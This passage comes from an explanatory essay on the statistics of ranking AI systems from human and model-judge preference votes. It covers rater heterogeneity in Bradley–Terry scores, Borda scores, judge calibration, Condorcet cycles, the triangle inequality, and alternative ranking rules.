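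The formula has no term for the voter. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* because it treats all votes as if they came from one average person. Here is what happens when two groups have different gaps.

| Group | Share of raters | Gap in favour of X | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for X | 40% | +10 | 99.995% |
| Moderately for Y | 60% | −2 | 11.9% |
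| Everyone | 100% | +2.8 on average | 47.2% |

The average gap is (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 2) = 2.8. If everyone had a gap of 2.8, X would win 94% of the votes. But X wins only 47%, and fitting one pair of scores to the votes would give a gap of −0.11, in favour of Y.

This happens because a win rate can't exceed 100%, so very large gaps have little effect on it. If the first group's gap were 5 instead of 10, the average gap would fall from 2.8 to 0.8, but X's win rate would fall only from 47.2% to 46.9%. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, make the general point that with one vote per person, even an unlimited number of voters can show only whether the average win probability is above one half. The average gap can still favor the system with the lower win probability.

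Whether this is a failure depends on the evaluator's aim. Y should win if the aim is to find the system that more people prefer, because 60% of raters lean towards Y. X should win if the aim is to maximise average utility and the gaps measure utility. It is doubtful that they do, because a gap of 10 means that a person picks X's output almost every time, which could happen if X's outputs are always slightly better. Aiyer and Shao treat gaps as utilities by assuming that a given difference in utility produces equally consistent votes from everyone, which raises a problem similar to that of comparing rating scales between people.

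### How many votes per person are enough?

If we accept that assumption, repeated votes from the same person can reveal the average gap. Aiyer and Shao analyse several methods. In one of them, each person compares X and Y d times on the same kind of task, and W is the number of times X wins. The estimate of that person's gap is

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

A person who picks X in three of four votes gets an estimate of 1.83 − 1 = 0.83. Someone who picks X all four times gets 2.08, whereas the usual formula gives infinity. The evaluator then averages these estimates over people.

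With one vote per person, each estimate is 1 for a vote for X and −1 for a vote for Y, so the average contains the same information as the win rate. In the example with gaps of +10 and −2, the expected average is −0.06 with one vote per person and −0.08 with four. It has the correct, positive sign at eight votes, but at twenty it is still only 0.25, far below the true average gap of 2.8, because twenty votes are too few to distinguish someone who picks X 99% of the time from someone who picks X 99.995% of the time.

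Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeated votes needed to rank systems correctly by average utility grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two systems. No method can do better in the worst case. But most datasets lack even a modest number of repeated votes. An early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per person, spread across many pairs of models and many tasks.

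### What a fitted score measures

When there are more than two systems, each score has to fit the votes on several pairs at once. The best-fitting scores make each system's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If every pair carries the same weight, a system that wins more often against the others on average therefore gets a higher score. This average is the system's Borda score, which takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put forward a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines it as

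Borda score of X = Σ μ(Y) × p(X beats Y),

where the sum runs over the possible opponents, μ(Y) is how often Y is the opponent, and p(X beats Y) is the share of votes that X wins against Y.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof of this result for reward models, which are AI models that learn from people's votes to score outputs. It credits the proof to Siththaranjan and colleagues. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the scores rank outputs exactly by Borda score, even when raters disagree, if there are unlimited votes and the model can give each output any score. The same mathematics applies to a leaderboard of systems.

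A fitted score therefore measures how well a system does against all the others, and two systems' scores can rank them in the opposite order from their direct votes. Suppose X wins 52% of its votes against Y and 60% against Z, while Y wins 80% against Z. X's average win rate is 56% and Y's is (48 + 80)/2 = 64%, so Y gets the higher score although X wins their direct comparison. An evaluator who only wants to compare X and Y should use the direct votes if there are enough of them.

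The scores also don't show how the population divides. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations choosing between six models, called a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. The second has ten equal groups with varied rankings. Both populations give identical results for every pair, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks a, b and c at the top in both cases. Everyone in the second population has one of those three as their favourite, but 40% of people in the first rank all three at the bottom.

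The same difficulty arose earlier with random rankings. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the types of preference in a mixed population requires rankings of three or more outputs. Sher and colleagues' remedy, following the same people through several choices, would also distinguish these two populations, because anyone in the divided population who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, which isn't true in the varied one.

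Real votes seem to violate the one-score assumption too. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested it on votes from Arena and linked its failures to how similar two models' answers are. One possible cause is differences between voters. Another is the effect of seeing similar answers within a single vote, and the paper could not separate the two with its data.

### Model judges that predict a share of people

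Evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges in place of human voters. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of its users' votes. The reward model scores two answers and converts the difference into a probability, which counts as a fractional vote. Arena trained a version on votes through April 2026 and tested it on models released later. AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes, and it placed the better model ahead in over 90% of pairs when the real difference exceeded 10 points on Arena's scale. This is strong evidence that AutoEval predicts Arena's rankings, but it also leaves out anything those rankings don't measure.

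*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trained judges to predict the share of a population that would prefer an output, whereas judges usually learn to name a winner. It tried two methods at roughly the same labelling cost.

1. Collect ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts, and train the judge to write the resulting share, such as 70%.
2. Collect one vote on each of 50,000 prompts, and train the judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer by how close it is to the vote.

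In the more successful version of the second method, the reward is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the judge's stated probability that output B is better, and y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of people prefer B. A judge that answers 100% gets an average reward of 0.70, one that answers 50% gets 0.75, and one that answers 70% gets 0.79, the highest possible. The judge can therefore learn the correct share from data with only one vote per prompt.

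Li and colleagues tested two small models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, on 1,000 further prompts with ten votes each. The table compares this version with the untrained models and with a correction that rescales a model's output probabilities by one number.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, untrained | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Mean squared error, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.117 |
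| Mean squared error, trained | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Same winner after swapping the outputs, untrained | 73% | 50% |
| Same winner after swapping the outputs, trained | 89% | 90% |

Training clearly helped, mainly by making the judges less sensitive to which output came first. For Gemma, however, the simple correction achieved most of the reduction in error and gave slightly better calibration on one of the two measures. The remaining errors are also large, since a mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Some of this is noise in the target, because an estimate from ten votes is typically off by about 16 points when the population is evenly divided.

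A more basic limitation is that the votes in training and in this test came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, rather than from people. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each labelled. The trained Gemma judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But agreement with a majority doesn't show that a judge can tell a 55% preference from a 90% one, so this work doesn't yet show how well such judges predict how a real population would split. Even a judge that predicted the split perfectly would, after averaging over prompts, give a win rate and not a preference between systems.

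### When raters must pick one answer

Evaluators normally check a model judge by comparing its answers with human ones. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that this check can select the wrong judge if people must pick one answer when they find several reasonable. If we ignore careless mistakes, their model for a question such as "Is this comment toxic?" comes down to

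share answering yes = share who find only yes reasonable + f × share who find both reasonable,

where f is how often people in the second group pick yes when they have to choose.

Suppose 40% of raters think only no is reasonable, 60% think either answer is, and f is 20%. Then 12% of raters answer yes. We would get the same result if 12% of raters thought only yes was reasonable and the other 88% thought only no was. Yet 60% of raters accept yes in the first case and 12% in the second.

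Suppose two judges assess the comment that 60% of raters find ambiguous. Judge A considers "no" the only reasonable answer. Judge B, like most of the raters, considers both answers reasonable, but says "yes" when it must choose. Judge A scores better on the usual check because most people answered "no". However, judge B would be more useful to a website that wants to hide comments that most people could reasonably call toxic.

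Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models to judge the toxicity of online comments. Common checks selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after accounting for raters who found both answers reasonable. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions to use it when both answers seem reasonable.

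Votes between two outputs have the same problem when a voter has no real preference. When Arena collects votes from ordinary chats, it lets people skip and leaves out the skipped votes. Suppose 12% of people prefer X's output, 8% prefer Y's and 80% skip. X's win rate is then 12/20 = 60%. If the 80% had to choose and picked at random, the win rate would be 52%. Both figures describe the same people, so an evaluator should report the share of skips and ties beside the win rate.

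## Comparing three or more systems

The population preference probability is enough to rank two systems, but the pairwise probabilities among three systems may not give a ranking, even if an evaluator estimates all of them correctly.

Take again the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY (best first), each held by a third of raters. The first and third groups prefer X to Y, the first and second prefer Y to Z, and the second and third prefer Z to X. Therefore

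P[X ≻ Y] = P[Y ≻ Z] = P[Z ≻ X] = 2/3.

The population's preferences form a cycle, although every rater ranks the systems consistently. The French philosopher Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Whichever system the evaluator puts first, two thirds of raters prefer one of the others to it, and recruiting more raters would not change that.

### The triangle inequality

There is a limit to how strong such a circle can be. If every rater has a consistent ranking, then for any three systems

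P[X ≻ Y] + P[Y ≻ Z] − P[X ≻ Z] ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality, and we can derive it in three steps.

1. Take one rater's ranking. Score 1 if X is above Y, add 1 if Y is above Z, and subtract 1 if X is above Z.
2. If X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X must be above Z, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one or neither of the first two holds, the total cannot be more than 1 either.
3. The left side of the inequality is the average of these totals over the population. An average of numbers that are all at most 1 is also at most 1.

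Since P[Z ≻ X] = 1 − P[X ≻ Z], an equivalent form is

P[X ≻ Y] + P[Y ≻ Z] + P[Z ≻ X] ≤ 2.

The three probabilities of 2/3 add up to 2, the maximum for three systems, so they are the strongest possible circle of equal probabilities. Three probabilities of 0.8 would add up to 2.4, which no population of consistent raters could produce. For a circle of k systems, the sum must be at least 1 and at most k − 1, because every ranking contains at least one link of the circle but cannot contain all of them.

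The inequality also applies when there is no circle. If 90% of raters prefer X to Y and 90% prefer Y to Z, at least 80% must prefer X to Z.

### Six or more systems

For up to five systems, some population of consistent raters could have produced the probabilities if and only if the triangle inequality holds for every set of three systems. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, credits this result to a 1980 proof, which also showed that the inequality is not sufficient for six or more systems.

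Probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality and still be impossible if each rater ranks the systems in a consistent order. In an example with six systems, A to F, every rater prefers D to B and C, E to A and C, and F to A and B. Half of the raters prefer A to D, half prefer B to E, half prefer C to F, and raters divide evenly on all the other pairs. These probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality. But a rater who prefers A to D cannot also prefer B to E, because she would then prefer A to D, D to B, B to E and E to A. Preferring C to F along with either A to D or B to E creates a similar cycle. Each rater can therefore hold at most one of these three preferences, so the shares of raters who hold them cannot add up to more than 100%, but in the example they add up to 150%.

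Complete lists of conditions exist only for small numbers of systems. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) covers up to seven options, while Sprumont describes the problem as open beyond six. In *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, Doignon and Saito (2022) do not expect a manageable list that covers every number of options, because a related problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Trying every ranking also soon becomes impractical, since ten systems have 3,628,800 possible rankings and the 28 models in the HUMAINE study have about 3 × 10²⁹.

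An evaluator can still check every set of three. For 28 models this means 6,552 inequalities, which a computer can check instantly. A clear failure rules out a population of consistent raters, but passing every check does not prove that such a population exists.

### A check on raters' answers

SPA raters give probabilities rather than rankings, but the triangle inequality also applies to them. A rater may not know how she would rank three systems after reading much more. Her answers are coherent if they match some set of probabilities for the six possible rankings. The proof above then applies to her answers, with the probabilities of her possible rankings replacing the shares of raters. If every rater's answers satisfy the inequality, so do the averages.

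If the averages violate the inequality by more than sampling error can explain, some raters must have given incoherent answers. To test this, the evaluator can add up each rater's three answers around the circle and use a t-test to check whether the average total is above 2. If different raters judged different pairs, the test works only if the groups come from the same population and have the same exposure.

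It is better to check each rater's answers as well, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. A rater who answers 90% for X over Y, 90% for Y over Z and 60% for X over Z breaks the inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. Given her first two answers, the third should have been at least 80%.

This check won't catch most careless raters. Someone who always writes 50% passes, and someone who picks three numbers at random passes two times out of three. It can also fail a careful rater whose preferences really are circular.

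### Do people have circular preferences?

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. He had eight students choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles, and he counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student picked it more than half the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky's rule is the wrong test. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets a student at the nearest of three places. She picks the alumni centre over the library on two of the three days, the library over the coffee shop on two, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre on two. By Tversky's rule her preferences are circular, but each day she ranks the places consistently by distance.

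They therefore used the triangle inequality to test whether people's choices could have come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Tversky had selected his eight students from a group of 18 for their apparent tendency to choose in circles. Even so, only six of them violated the inequality, and only one did so significantly. Of 107 other data sets, each pooling the choices of many people, 12 violated the inequality. Four of those violations were significant, about as many as expected by chance. The three researchers also ran a new experiment in which 18 students chose between gambles from three sets, judging every pair 20 times. Only 2 of the 54 tests were significant, and both involved the same student.

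Birnbaum (2011) replied in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that this test can miss circular preferences. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on 66 occasions out of 100, and have the reverse preferences on the other 34. This person's preferences are always circular, but they pass the test because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is less than 1. When someone's preferences are always circular, the inequality fails only if more than two thirds of the circles run in the same direction.

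Birnbaum recommends looking at all the choices a person makes in one block of questions, and asking each question twice to estimate how often people make mistakes. He also doubted the 2011 tests' assumption that a person's repeated choices are independent. For 15 of the 18 students in the new experiment, choices made close together were more alike than choices made further apart. Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, answered in *Reply* (2013) that the data passed an established test of independence and that the false-alarm rates of Birnbaum's newer tests were unknown.

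Despite this dispute, both sides agree that the evidence for circular preferences is weak. In one study, Birnbaum estimated that about 1% of people had truly circular preferences among three gambles.

Raters comparing AI systems have more to consider than a prize and a probability, which could make circles more common. For example, a rater might prefer whichever system wins on most of three criteria, such as accuracy, speed and brevity. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of this kind as voters and searched for circles among models in 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. It found at least one circle in 51 subjects. This criterion was easy to meet, because a subject counted if any three of six measures produced a circle among any three models. Still, the result shows that a rater who decides this way could easily have circular preferences.

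If such a rater is sure of her preferences, she will give high probabilities for all three comparisons around the circle, and her answers will violate the inequality. The average probabilities may still satisfy it if other raters prefer the systems in the reverse circle.

### The 2022 averages

The five comparisons in the 2022 story experiment happen to form a circle.

| Comparison | Average answer |
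|---|---|
| Ada over human | 0.420 |
| Human over davinci | 0.544 |
| Davinci over curie | 0.575 |
| Curie over babbage | 0.630 |
| Babbage over ada | 0.688 |
| **Total** | **2.857** |

With five systems in a circle, the total must be between 1 and 4, so a population of consistent raters could have produced these averages. The next table gives one such population, though many others would fit equally well.

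| Ranking, best to worst | Share |
|---|---|
| Davinci, curie, babbage, ada, human | 39.8% |
| Human, ada, babbage, curie, davinci | 29.0% |
| Human, davinci, curie, babbage, ada | 17.7% |
| Babbage, curie, davinci, human, ada | 5.8% |
| Human, curie, davinci, babbage, ada | 5.5% |
| Ada, human, babbage, curie, davinci | 2.2% |

A rater who was unsure of her ranking would contribute a little to several rows, so these shares don't have to be separate groups of people.

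Passing this check is weak evidence that the answers are good, because five random numbers between 0 and 1 would pass 59 times out of 60. A stricter check would need all three comparisons among some set of three writers, but the experiment covered only five of the ten possible pairs.

The averages also agree on an order: human, davinci, curie, babbage, ada. But their sizes do not fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which each writer has one score. To see this, we can convert the other four averages into score gaps and add them to get the gap between the human and ada:

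0.18 + 0.30 + 0.53 + 0.79 = 1.80.

A gap of 1.80 means raters should prefer the human to ada with a probability of 0.86. The observed figure was 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. If the answers for each of the four pairs had a standard deviation of 0.3 and independent errors, the 95% interval for the prediction would be 0.78 to 0.91. The interval for the observed figure is about 0.50 to 0.66.

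Other models that place the writers on a single scale also cannot fit these averages exactly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, explain that such models imply strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the preference for the best writer over the worst to be at least as strong as any step between them. The largest step here is 0.688, for babbage over ada, so the human should be preferred to ada with at least that probability. The observed average is 0.108 lower, but this is only about two standard errors, so the evidence against single-scale models in general is weaker than the evidence against Bradley–Terry.

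One possible explanation is that most raters agreed about which machine stories were better but disagreed about whether they liked human stories more than machine ones. The wide spread of answers about ada and the human fits this explanation. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives a similar example from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but chose KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. This could happen if 39% of people always preferred fruit snacks to both chocolates and most people liked KitKat more than M&M's.

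Another possible explanation is that comparing a human story with a machine story is harder than comparing two machine stories, which would keep answers about ada and the human closer to 50%. Si shows that difficulty and differing tastes can sometimes be told apart. If people choose X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time and X over Z only 60% of the time, the figures break the triangle inequality, so differences in taste alone cannot explain them. The 2022 averages don't break it, so both explanations remain possible.

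The order of the names in the questions may also have contributed, because an upward bias in raters' numbers would weaken the apparent preference for the human over ada and strengthen the other four preferences. A bias of 7 percentage points in every answer would be enough to explain the mismatch. After we subtract it, the average for the human over ada is 0.65, which matches the prediction from the other four corrected averages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky saw a related pattern in their image experiment, where the raters they excluded were less willing to give a low probability to one system than a high probability to the other. They did not use that filter in the story experiment.

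An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking each rater about all ten pairs and swapping the order of the names for half the raters.

### Ways to rank systems anyway

Even when every rater is consistent, different ranking rules can choose different winners. Suppose raters have these rankings.

| Ranking, best to worst | Share |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 33% |
| Y, X, Z | 22% |
| Y, Z, X | 9% |
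| Z, X, Y | 18% |
| Z, Y, X | 18% |

51% of raters prefer X to Y, 55% prefer X to Z, and 64% prefer Y to Z. Three simple rules each lead to a different choice of system.

| Rule | Winner | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beats every other system directly | X | There may be no such system |
| Highest average win probability | Y | The result depends on which other systems are included |
| First choice of the most raters | Z | It ignores everything below first place |

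The first rule suits a company that will use only one system, because no other system would beat the winner in a direct comparison. It fails when preferences are circular, but a winner may often exist in practice. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that, in votes from an early Arena dataset, GPT-4 beat every other model in the study, although the votes violated stronger conditions such as strong stochastic transitivity.

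Average win probability always gives a ranking, except when there are exact ties. Here Y ranks first, with an average of 56.5% compared with 53% for X, because Y does so well against Z. If the evaluator removed Z, X would rank first, even though raters' preferences between X and Y had not changed. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bradley–Terry leaderboards have the same weakness.

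Counting first choices puts Z on top with 36%, although most raters prefer each of the other systems to Z. This rule also needs information that pairwise probabilities don't contain, so an SPA evaluator would have to ask raters for the chance that each system would be their favourite.

Another option is to choose at random, using the maximal lotteries Sprumont describes. A maximal lottery sets each system's chance of being chosen so that, on average, no other choice would win a majority against the lottery. If one system beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. In the circle of 2/3s, each system has a one in three chance. This treats the systems in a circle fairly, but few companies would want to choose a supplier at random.

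If users can try several systems, the evaluator may care more about whether the top few include one that suits each user. Haghtalab and colleagues propose that, for any system outside the top k, at most 1/k of users should prefer it to every system in the top k. In their example, the Bradley–Terry ranking fails this test because 40% of people, more than a third, ranked its top three models at the bottom. The ranking would pass only if that group's first choice moved into the top three, but the other 60% like that model least, so it would then rank above models they prefer.

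Haghtalab and colleagues prove that their method for choosing k systems comes within a factor of about 16 of this standard. For three systems, that guarantee is empty because 16/3 is more than 100% of users. The method did much better than guaranteed in experiments with data based on Arena votes. It needs several comparisons from each user, and that number grows roughly in proportion to k.
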